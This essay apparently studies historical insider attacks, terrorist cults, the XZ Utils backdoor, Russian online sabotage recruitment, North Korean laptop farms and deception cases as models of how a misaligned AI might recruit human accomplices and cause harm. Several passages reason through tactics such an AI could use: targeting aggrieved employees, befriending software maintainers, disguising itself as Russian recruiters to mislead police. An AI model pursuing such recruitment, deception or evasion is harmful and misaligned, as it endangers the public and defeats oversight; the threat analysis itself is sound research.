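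Without the flask evidence, the list of fourteen people is much less useful. The US Department of Justice counted 15 American and three foreign laboratories that had the same strain, and the committee wanted a proper review of inconsistent traces of the strain at an overseas site linked to a terrorist group. An insider still seems by far the most likely culprit, but which insider is less certain.

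People missed warnings about Ivins. After his death, a court-authorized panel found that his psychiatric history would have barred him from working with anthrax if the Army had known about it. CBS News reported that he had named his psychiatrist on disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her. The panel's chairman had consulted for the FBI on the case, and a commentary in The Hospitalist objected that such double roles can bias an expert's opinion. A man's history also looks more alarming once the FBI has named him as a murderer. But people could have noticed the laboratory's poor records at the time. Investigators later found that Ivins hadn't recorded 14 withdrawals from the flask. The FBI also relied on him as an expert early in its investigation.

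If Ivins sent the letters, his aims probably limited the death toll more than his abilities did. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, think he wanted to renew interest in the danger of anthrax and may not have meant to kill or sicken anyone. They believe far more people would have died if he had. Two of the letters included advice to take penicillin, which fits this account, but the letters to the senators did not. The same access might therefore have allowed a much worse attack, but that conclusion depends on what his motives were, and he never confessed.

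An AI would have had trouble finding such a person. If 1% of people complied, as in the earlier hypothetical example, approaching all fourteen people with access would have given it only about a 13% chance of recruiting anyone, and some of the fourteen would probably have reported it. It might do better by appealing to a sense of duty. A scientist who would never help to kill people might agree to something reckless to alert the country to a threat.

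### Why organisations overlook insiders

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites, but many of its ten lessons come from banks, armies and bodyguards. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Yet organisations that consider their staff an elite tend to assume that disloyalty happens elsewhere, while casinos and diamond mines expect their employees to steal. After Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in 1984, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused for political reasons, and two of the bodyguards killed her that October.

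Managers also trust background checks too much. People can change after an employer hires them, and even a loyal employee may give in to threats. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast by holding hostage the families of the two managers needed to open its vault. Prosecutors charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that insiders won't conspire with one another. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database, but none of the nuclear security experts in a survey considered a group of insiders a highly credible threat.

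Organizations can ignore even obvious warnings if acting on them is a nuisance. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had defended suicide bombers to his colleagues for years. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and he was about to transfer to another base, so his superiors kept giving him good reviews. One counterterrorism office had intercepted his emails to a suspected terrorist, but it and a second office each thought the other was monitoring him.

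Several of the other lessons concern the gap between written rules and what people do. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. The guards were so used to false alarms that they took the noise for construction work. Years earlier, the site's security contractor had told guards which buildings would be targeted in mock attacks, then collected bonuses for the excellent results. Insiders know such weaknesses, so managers shouldn't rely on any single safeguard. For example, Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database to see whether anyone was investigating him.

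The last two lessons are to take well-meaning but reckless employees as seriously as malicious ones, and to prepare for prevention to fail. In 2010, a year before the Fukushima disaster, Japanese officials were so keen to present nuclear power as safe that they advised against a drill based on an earthquake, and the local government practised for heavy snow instead.

Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected failures, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often organisations catch insiders in time. They mention a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague. The figure leaves out everyone who worried their colleagues and then did nothing, so it doesn't show that most sabotage is easy to prevent. Suppose one person in a workforce of 10,000 is planning sabotage and 5% of the others behave oddly enough to cause concern. About 500 people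 would then show the same warning signs as the saboteur.

The same signs could help a recruiter. In that study, 92% of the cases followed a dismissal, demotion, dispute or similar event at work. An AI looking for people who are willing and well placed could start with employees who complain about their bosses online. There would be fewer promising candidates if employers treated employees better, and Bunn and Sagan think treating them better is neither difficult nor expensive.

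### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts the worldwide total at 40,000 to 60,000, most of them in Russia, and the sect's assets at about $1 billion. Aum recruited scientists from leading universities, and its chief chemist reportedly joined because its research facilities were better than his university's.

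Very few of these people knew what Aum was doing. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of a study that interviewed members in prison, says that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the killings themselves. Ordinary members staffed the weapons laboratories and factories, often without knowing their purpose. This is good evidence that unwitting accomplices can do a great deal of work for a murderous plan, at least when they already obey the person in charge. The inner circle had become involved gradually. Its members hid an accidental death, then killed a man who wanted to leave, and after that they were too implicated to leave themselves.

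Aum's nerve gas killed eight people and injured about 140 in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice. On 20 March 1995, five of the sect's leaders released sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800. The ministry says the subway attack was meant to prevent a police raid. Aum knew about the raid because some of the soldiers it had recruited passed on the police's plans. Former Aum members told the Senate's investigators that about 100 serving or former members of the armed forces had joined, although the military admitted to only 20.

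Aum's biological programme failed completely. The sect made enormous quantities of what it hoped was botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison, and sprayed it near targets that included the parliament and Narita airport, but nobody fell ill. It then tried anthrax. In the summer of 1993, people living near its building in Tokyo's Kameido district made more than 150 complaints about foul smells over two days. Officials asked to look inside, but Aum refused. The officials took a sample of the fluid that had run down the building's walls and stored it in a refrigerator.

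Nobody tested that sample for microbes until 1999. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that it contained a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals, which is generally harmless to healthy people. About 7,000 people lived in the area most at risk, and a survey of 39 local medical facilities found no sign of anthrax among them. The police already suspected Aum of kidnapping its opponents, but they lacked strong evidence and left the group alone. If someone had tested the sample in 1993, the police might have discovered the weapons programme before either of the sarin attacks.

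Asahara concluded from these failures that the United States had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

### The Rajneeshee poisonings

Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had more success with a much less ambitious plan. They lived in a commune in rural Oregon and wanted to win a county election in November 1984, partly by making other voters too ill to vote. About a dozen people knew of the plot. *Novel Dutch Self-Assessment Biosecurity Toolkit to Identify Biorisk Gaps* recounts that members grew salmonella in the commune's own laboratory and used it to contaminate ten salad bars. They needed no special access, since the salad bars were open to the public. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports 751 infections, 45 hospitalizations and no deaths.

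The authorities took a year to find out what had happened. Two county officials had fallen ill that August after drinking water at the commune, but investigators at first blamed the outbreak on food handlers with poor hygiene. They learned the truth only after the group's leaders fell out and Rajneesh publicly accused his secretary in September 1985, long after the election. Investigators then searched the laboratory and found the strain that had made people ill.

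The poisonings were meant as a trial for election day, but the group didn't repeat them. It had also brought in thousands of homeless people to vote, and when the county blocked their registration, the group could no longer win the election and had no further use for poisoning. The plotters had chosen a disease that makes people miserable for a few days and never tried to cause mass deaths, so their success doesn't show that a small commune could have killed large numbers of people.

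### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and nearly every version of Linux includes it. For years its only maintainer was Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following spring, other accounts with almost no history complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to bring in more help. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually took over more of the work and gained the right to publish new versions.

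In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of the compression software XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. It would have let its creator take control of many of the computers running that version. Test editions of several Linux systems soon included it. About five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed while running an unrelated speed test that logging in took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to the backdoor and published a warning on 29 March. The editions that most servers used didn't yet contain the new version, and nobody has reported an attack that used the backdoor.

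Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, so the number of people who knew about the backdoor could be one or several dozen. Many people suspect a government, mostly because the operation took so much patience. Collin was an unwitting accomplice, as was a developer at Red Hat, a Linux company, who helped Jia Tan stop error messages that the backdoor turned out to be causing. Those messages and the sudden appearance of impatient strangers were missed warnings, but maintainers of free software see errors and rude emails all the time.

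Bunn and Sagan's advice about screening employees would have been useless here because there was no employer. Jia Tan gained an insider's access by doing good work for two years and, as far as anyone knows, never met the people who granted it. Of the four cases, this is the easiest for an AI to copy, because it took only programming, correspondence and some false names, and the people involved were used to working with strangers they knew only through text.

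### Was skill the bottleneck?

In each case, a small group did, or nearly did, far more harm than would be expected from a group that size, but the groups faced different limits.

| Case | People who knew | Access | Harm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters | One, according to the FBI | Spores in an Army laboratory | 5 deaths, 17 others ill | Possibly the sender's aims |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About a dozen | Its own laboratories, and members in the armed forces | 21 deaths, about 6,000 injured | Disputed |
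| Rajneeshees | About a dozen | The commune's laboratory and public restaurants | 751 ill, no deaths | Modest aims |
| XZ Utils | Unknown | The right to publish new versions | None known | Discovery by chance |

Aum is the only one of the four that clearly wanted to cause mass casualties but couldn't, so any argument about whether an AI that supplied skill would have changed the outcome rests mostly on one very strange organisation.

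*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) notes that the sect's program failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff. What it lacked seems to have been knowledge. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum based on prison interviews, says its chief biologist was an expert on viruses who had little idea how to work with bacteria. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig contrasts this with chemistry, where a trained person can follow a recipe. Aum knew that it lacked experts, and in late 1994 it tried and failed to recruit Russian weapons engineers to restart a plant meant to produce sarin by the tonne.

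The comparison with chemistry is the best argument that skill was the limit. The same leader ran both programmes with the same money and need for secrecy, but only the chemical one killed people. If bad organisation had been the whole problem, the sarin should have failed too. But bad organisation may hinder a harder task more, so it may still be part of the explanation.

Plenty of evidence shows that Aum was badly organised. Its leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. When police arrested three of them over a land purchase in 1990, the sect assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its laboratories. Aum also ignored evidence that its weapons didn't work. Bleek reports that mice given the supposed toxin were unharmed, and that a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but never became ill. The sect sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. An AI adviser could have explained what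 these results meant, but the sect might have ignored its advice as well.

Danzig thinks biology requires more tacit knowledge than chemistry, meaning skill that people learn by practice and can't get from a book. An AI that can only talk to its users might be a poor substitute for that practice. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes an objection from scholars who think all science depends on tacit knowledge. One of them finds it even in using a bread machine that comes with instructions. If they are right, tacit knowledge can't by itself explain why Aum managed to make chemical weapons but not biological ones. It also can't be an absolute barrier, since people do learn to use bread machines. Trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI help test much more directly how far advice can replace practice.

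Bleek considers Aum's failure overdetermined, meaning that if the sect had fixed any one problem, others would still have been enough to stop it. The sect would have had to obtain a dangerous organism, grow it, avoid infecting its own members and then spread it effectively. If it had a 10% chance of succeeding at each of these four steps, its overall chance was one in 10,000. An AI that raised the chance of success at one step to 90% would still leave the group with less than a 0.1% chance overall, but one that raised it to 50% at all four would give the group about a 6% chance. Moderate AI help with every step could therefore be far more dangerous than extensive help with one.

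Skill and organisation also affect each other. Aum's science ministry had over 300 members. A group with expert AI help might need far fewer, which would leave it with fewer people to supervise and fewer who could reveal its plans. It would still have to do physical work near other people, and Aum's neighbours in Kameido needed no expertise to notice the smell. Police who remember Aum would probably test a sample straight away.

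If the AI were in charge instead of advising, it wouldn't have to please a leader like Asahara, but it might have the same problem with subordinates that he had. Its only information about the laboratory would be what its helpers told it or showed it on camera, and people who are frightened, paid by results or devoted to their leader all have reasons to exaggerate. It would also have to find willing helpers. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up only 0.02% of terrorist attacks. This could mean that hardly anyone wants to use biological weapons or that the difficulty puts off most people who do. Better AI advice would remove some of the difficulty, but it wouldn't create a dozen people with Aum's devotion, which Asahara built through years of personal authority and a series of shared crimes.

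Practical and organisational obstacles probably mattered more than missing facts, but the success with sarin suggests that skill mattered too. AI help would be most dangerous if it went to a small, disciplined group with laboratory experience, and it would add least to someone like Ivins, who already had the expertise and access.

Hardly any of these obstacles applied to XZ Utils, because everything happened on computers. Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project, while an AI could befriend the maintainers of a hundred projects at once. But discovering one attempt would put all the others at risk. Within weeks of Freund's warning, two open-source foundations reported that strangers had made similar approaches to JavaScript projects and told maintainers what to look for.

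## Records of saboteurs and workers recruited online

Jia Tan won the trust of people who worked entirely on computers, but an AI that wanted something done in the physical world would have to get strangers to do it. Russia and North Korea have both been recruiting such helpers remotely. Russian recruiters use messaging apps to hire people in Europe for arson, vandalism and spying. North Korean programmers pay Americans to keep company laptops in their homes, so that the programmers can pass for Americans working remotely. Many of the helpers never meet the people they work for, which makes them the closest human parallel to the accomplices of an AI that can only send messages and money.

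### A warehouse fire in London

In June 2023 Dylan Earl, a young cocaine dealer from Leicester, joined a Telegram channel devoted to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. He was soon talking to an account called Privet Bot ("Hi Bot"), which offered him money for "missions". The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe what happened next.

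On 20 March 2024 Earl offered a job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in south London. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver. Late that evening they drove to a warehouse in Leyton, and Rose set fire to it while Mensah streamed video to Earl. The group seems to have come together within a day.

The companies in the warehouse sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine, but of the five men convicted of the arson, only Earl knew this beforehand. Reeves said someone online had told him that the target was a "bad person". The jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement.

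The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage and took sixty firefighters to deal with. Nobody was hurt, though there were flats five metres from the warehouse wall. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency, so the damage was roughly 300 times what the recruiter paid. According to the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*, the handler had promised £9,000 but cut the fee because Earl went ahead without approval. Reeves said he expected £8,000 and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, so people further down the chain may have expected far more than the recruiter ever agreed to pay.

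The judge ruled that the arson had a terrorist connection for all five men, including those who didn't know its purpose, although their ignorance limited how much this added to their sentences. They still knew that they were burning down a building. People running the innocent-looking errands that Krook describes wouldn't know they were taking part in a crime, but an arson is much harder to divide into such errands than a delivery is.

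Privet Bot then pointed Earl to a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair that belonged to a Russian dissident. Earl planned to burn them down and discussed kidnapping the owner. Reeves and Mensah were still willing to discuss the job after learning who was paying, probably because they had helped for the money. The judge accepted that Reeves may have been trying to get the money he thought he was owed.

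Ashton Evans, a drug contact of Earl's, received part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire but never told the police. He later agreed to arrange the Mayfair attack for £25,000, but wanted to do it without hurting anyone. Earl said he wanted that too, but he kept planning after he realised that people lived above the shop. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and the attack never took place. Earl was sentenced to 17 years in custody, and the other four arsonists to between seven and twelve years.

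### Hiring by message

A few months after the fire, journalists contacted Privet Bot while posing as Valeri Ivanov, an Estonian land surveyor who needed money. OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024) includes much of the conversation. Automatic menus collected Ivanov's language and country, and then a person took over. The recruiter asked for an identity document, which the journalists had forged, and asked about Ivanov's military experience and whether he had ever killed anyone. The recruiter then offered $10,000 for burning a military vehicle or for a murder. Ivanov was first to practise with a petrol bomb in a forest and send a video. When he asked for the address of a target, the recruiter told him to suggest one himself.

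The recruiter needed no knowledge of Estonia and little skill at persuasion to hold this conversation. The account had advertised at least eight times to a Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers, so the people who wrote to it had selected themselves. An Estonian security expert called the method "trash fishing" because it rarely works but costs almost nothing. If only one subscriber in 50,000 proved useful, the channel would still supply eleven saboteurs.

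Russia adopted this approach partly because European countries had expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers. CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025) compares it to the Russian army's preference for overwhelming force over precision. The British defence institute RUSI held a workshop in Warsaw with police, researchers and journalists, some of whom had contacted recruiters undercover. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* reports that the recruiters asked only for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, didn't check them, and then offered a list of tasks. RUSI compares this to the gig economy, and it looks a lot like the marketplaces where AI agents now hire people. Training can be just as casual. Earl's handler told him to use the television spy drama *The Americans* as a manual.

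The pay is low. In RUSI's examples, graffiti earns a few dollars, putting up a camera earns $400, and serious crimes, including murder, earn at most $10,000. Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth as much as recruits in Western Europe. Some saboteurs are never paid, and an 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius got a used car instead of the promised €10,000. Paying little or nothing saves the recruiters money on each job, but it must also make it harder to keep capable recruits.

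Most payments are in cryptocurrency, and the recruiters make little effort to hide them. One blockchain analyst found that a single broker had paid three saboteurs about $1,000 each from the same wallet. Such links could help police find other recruits before they act, but police usually identify the wallets only after making arrests. Recruits also have to turn the money into cash. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager who received about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland, had to travel there from Denmark to convert it to cash.

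### Who takes the work

*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, by the political scientist Bart Schuurman (2026), statistically analyzes the backgrounds, activities and connections of 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and similar activities between 2022 and 2025. Most were men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented. More than a third had taken part in several operations, and more than a quarter had worked in several countries. Intelligence officers gave orders through handlers and intermediaries, in networks that kept their members apart.

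The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC have compiled a partly overlapping dataset of 172 perpetrators. Their update, ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), reports that about 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive, and 26% had criminal records. About half didn't live in the country they attacked, and most of these travellers earned only a few hundred euros. Roughly 90% acted with at least one other person, which is a reason to doubt the popular view that people recruited online usually act alone.

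ICCT sorts the perpetrators into young people, members of diasporas, criminals and extremists, believers in Russia's cause, and travellers. The 26 believers include "the group led by Dylan Earl", but the court found that four of the five arsonists didn't know they were working for Russia until afterwards, and the judge thought Earl's talk of ideology might have been role play. If ICCT counted the whole group, its figure of 15% for believers is probably too high.

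Some recruits were misled about much more than the client's identity. Young refugees often did not know who was paying them, and RUSI mentions Ukrainians who didn't understand the true nature of their tasks. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered members of a white supremacist chat group a reward for attacking the same house, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. An AI could just as easily write a different cover story for every group.

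People often call these recruits "disposable". The intelligence scholar Kevin Riehle (2026) objects that this label leads people to ignore unidentified agents who are moving on to more complex work. Schuurman's figures on reuse support part of his argument, and ICCT describes recruits who began with small tasks for little money and ended with major arson or explosives attacks. A small, low-paid first job therefore lets a recruiter who can't interview anyone in person test who follows instructions, and offer more serious work only to them.

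The data may overstate how common reuse is, because people who do more jobs have more chances to get caught. If police have a 20% chance of identifying the person behind each job, someone who does four jobs has a 59% chance of appearing in the data. But the most careful agents may do many jobs without appearing in it.

### How much harm they did and how many were caught

ICCT and GLOBSEC count 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland, 20 in France and 12 in the United Kingdom. The count includes foiled plots and acts as minor as vandalism. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, which counted only arson and serious sabotage, found two incidents in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024.

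Sources disagree about how often the plots succeed. In the first version of the ICCT and GLOBSEC count, saboteurs carried out 89 of 110 plots and the authorities foiled 21, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. But The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* summarises a Financial Times report that more plots had failed than succeeded. Both could be right, because a fire is public but security services may not disclose a plot they stopped. The 81% success rate is therefore probably too high, and it also counts completed graffiti jobs as successes.

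It's even harder to say what share of the saboteurs get caught. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service said in 2024 that criminals working for Russia were unreliable and that the authorities could usually "roll them up pretty effectively". Estonia's security service told reporters that it had quickly detected most recruitment attempts and prevented any significant damage, according to the Odessa Journal, though it can't count the attempts it missed. The record looks much worse in Germany, where the authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely identified the perpetrators. Some of these attempts probably had nothing to do with Russia, but ICCT and GLOBSEC could confidently attribute only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years.

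Recruits often do the work badly. In September 2024, two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn equipment that a manufacturer was making for Ukraine, but couldn't set it on fire. The London group filmed their own crime, and Rose dropped a large knife at the scene.

A few operations could have killed many more people. In the summer of 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania exploded or caught fire at DHL depots in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. If one had gone off in the air, it might have brought down a cargo plane. In November 2025, three Ukrainians blew up a railway track in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the damaged section. One of the three reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence and had already tried to blow up a factory in Ukraine, so he was not a stranger hired for a single job. Neither ICCT nor RUSI describes a completed attack that caused mass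 deaths, and most incidents fall below the lowest grade on the scale in the first section.

Russia wants to frighten people and weaken support for Ukraine, which doesn't require mass deaths. After the railway explosion, Poland closed the last Russian consulate in the country and sent thousands of soldiers to guard infrastructure. RUSI argues that even failed attacks spread fear and use up police time. An AI that wanted to cause panic could benefit from incompetent recruits in the same way, but one that wanted to kill large numbers of people couldn't, and each failure would warn its targets.

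### The Americans who hosted laptops

North Korea runs a much quieter scheme. A North Korean programmer, often based in China, applies for a remote job at an American company under a stolen identity. The company sends a laptop to what it thinks is the new employee's home. An American accomplice there connects the laptop to the internet and installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad. Most of the salary the company pays ends up overseas. The company's managers are unwitting accomplices, since they have given a stranger an insider's access.

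Figures from court cases show how little the helpers earned compared with what the scheme brought in.

| Helper | Companies affected | Revenue from the scheme | Helpers' pay | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | More than 300 | More than $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000, shared with four others | 108 and 92 months |
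| Erick Prince | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

The figures for Chapman come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) and, for her fees, Fortune (2025). She earned about 1% of the revenue, and the Wangs' group earned about 14%. Knoot ran his "laptop farm" in Nashville for about a year, and the companies spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Prince was involved from 2020 to 2024.

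These operations lasted much longer than Earl's sabotage, probably because a laptop on a shelf doesn't attract attention. They also gained more valuable access. In early 2024, someone working with the Wangs copied export-controlled military data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026) reports that a Virginia man with a top secret clearance pleaded guilty in October 2026 to helping North Korean workers get remote jobs, so passing the government's checks evidently doesn't mean that someone will refuse such work.

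Prosecutors have become more active. Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth laptop hosts sentenced in five months. In September 2026, federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to Jonathan Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026). Researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. If agents could find 40 such homes in one state, willing hosts can't be very rare.

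An AI that could do a programmer's job would lack much the same things as the North Koreans: a legal identity, an American address and a bank account. The Wangs also provided shell companies whose accounts received millions of dollars. Their help closely resembles the early part of Karnofsky's scenario, in which people rent property and servers in their own names for AIs that earn the money. The Justice Department says that North Korea's remote workers together bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which would pay for a lot of computing. But AIs would need a very different kind of help to establish a base that could resist a government.

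### The people behind the messages

Both schemes involved more human contact than a purely online recruiter could offer. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. ICCT describes Ukrainian refugees contacted by someone they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence. It also mentions eleven Serbs who reportedly trained in Serbia before carrying out provocations in France and Germany. The operation in which vandals painted red handprints on the Paris Holocaust Memorial also relied heavily on traditional intelligence methods, as War on the Rocks explains, even though the painting looks like an easy job for strangers.

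An AI would have no old classmates or wartime acquaintances, but it might still arrange something like the London fire, where nobody seems to have met the recruiter. The railway attack and the Wangs' business suggest that more dangerous or longer-running work is easier to arrange when somebody in the chain already knows and trusts the people in charge.

A state also pays and protects the recruiters. Western police can't easily arrest an officer in Moscow, so Russia can lose a hundred recruits and quickly start recruiting again. Eight other people charged in the Wang case remain at large. An AI's developers could switch it off once they traced a plot to it, so it would risk much more each time someone reported an approach, as in the earlier calculation about secret recruitment.

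Tracing a plot to an AI could be difficult. A German security official told OCCRP that recruits often don't know whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service. According to the abstract of Schuurman's *Russia's low-level agents*, investigators can sometimes connect recruits to Russia because its officers are careless. They may find those connections late or not at all. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT and GLOBSEC added most recently, they discovered 29 only in retrospect. An AI could exploit this by posing as one of the Russian recruiters that police already know about. The people it hired couldn't tell the difference, and the police might spend months looking for a handler in Moscow.

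## Records of institutions misled by one person or one error

The people whom Russia and North Korea hired knew that they were working for somebody. But a person can also do great harm by doing an ordinary job on false information, so a deceiver doesn't always need to recruit anyone. The more brittle the institution, the further the harm spreads. In most of the well-documented cases, somebody did check. The check usually worked if its information came through a different channel from the error, and usually failed otherwise.

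### The Portuguese banknotes

Artur Alves dos Reis planned his fraud in 1924, while in a Portuguese prison for embezzlement and illegal arms dealing. According to *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004), Reis had noticed that the Bank of Portugal, a private company with the sole right to issue banknotes, had by 1924 issued notes worth more than 100 times its share capital, although a law of 1887 limited them to twice that capital. He had also noticed that the bank had no department that looked for duplicate serial numbers.

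Reis forged contracts in which the Bank authorised him to order notes for a secret loan to Angola, then a Portuguese colony. His associates, who didn't know the whole plan, took the contracts to Waterlow and Sons, a London printer that already had the Bank's plates. They said the Bank's directors were divided over the loan, so the printer must not contact the Bank directly. Sir William Waterlow, the printer's chairman, asked for the governor's approval, but he sent his request through one of the associates, who passed it to Reis, and Reis forged the governor's reply.

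The notes were genuine except that the Bank of Portugal hadn't ordered them. When a suspicious bank manager sent one to the Bank, it replied that the note was good. Reis founded his own bank to get rid of the money and began buying shares in the Bank of Portugal, the only institution that could start proceedings against counterfeiters of its notes. By early November 1925 he had 10,000 of the 45,000 voting shares he needed. Then a Lisbon newspaper asked how his new bank could make enormous loans without taking deposits. The newspaper wrongly suspected a German plot to seize Portugal's colonies, but its articles led a counterfeiting expert to examine the notes and find duplicate serial numbers.

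By Wigan's figures, Reis spent notes worth about £1 million, or 0.88% of Portugal's annual output. The same share of the American economy today would be more than $250 billion. Wigan estimates that this increased the country's cash and bank reserves by 5.9%. Bull (1997), in *Alves Reis and the Portuguese Bank Note Scandal of 1925*, puts the illicit notes at about 16.5% of all banknotes in circulation. The 300 million escudos that Reis planned to print would have made up a similar share, so Bull probably counts the notes delivered, while Wigan counts only those spent.

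The political effect is harder to measure. In May 1926, less than six months after the scandal broke, the army overthrew the government, and the dictatorship that followed lasted until 1974. One historian of the fraud blames it for the dictatorship, while another thinks it only destabilised the government. Wigan takes a middle position. The economy had been stabilising since 1924, so some extraordinary event probably helped set off the coup, and the scandal made the government look incompetent and corrupt. But officers had already attempted two coups in 1925 before the scandal broke, and inflation had cut generals' real pay to less than half its 1914 level. The scandal may have made a coup somewhat more likely, but it is weak evidence that a forger can bring down a healthy state.

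Waterlow was an unwitting accomplice with enormous leverage, and one direct conversation with the governor would probably have ended the fraud. He did once break the rule against contacting the governor directly, writing to thank him for a letter that Reis had forged, but nothing came of it.

### Curveball

In early 2000, American intelligence agencies began receiving reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He said Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed on almost 100 reports under the codename Curveball, but wouldn't let the Americans interview him. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of an official investigation into the intelligence failure, found that the US Defense Department's human intelligence service didn't try to establish whether he was telling the truth. The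 service considered itself a "conduit" and left that to the analysts, who could judge only whether his story was plausible.

There were plenty of warnings that Curveball was unreliable. An American who met him once, in May 2000, noticed that he was badly hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to fool the satellites.

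In their joint assessment of October 2002, the agencies went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them. They attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but every source except Curveball had supplied only one report. Of these others, one was a known fabricator whose report nobody had withdrawn, and another later retracted his story.

Around the same time, a representative of the foreign intelligence service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he couldn't imagine that the case depended on one man. In December, one of his officers argued heatedly with the analyst who knew the subject best, and the analyst won. A memo summarising their meeting played down the doubts and listed as confirmation a claim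 that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design and found that it worked. The arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built such a replica, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, spent days removing dubious claims from the speech he gave to the United Nations in February 2003. Nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball, and senior CIA officials still disagree about who had warned whom. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion. The war killed well over 100,000 civilians, so this case, unlike the Portuguese fraud, reached the mass-casualty grade.

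### Whether the believers did more than the deceiver

Curveball said in 2011 that he had made the story up because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. His lie worked largely because his listeners already believed something similar. American agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to do so again. When searches found nothing, analysts took this as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding weapons.

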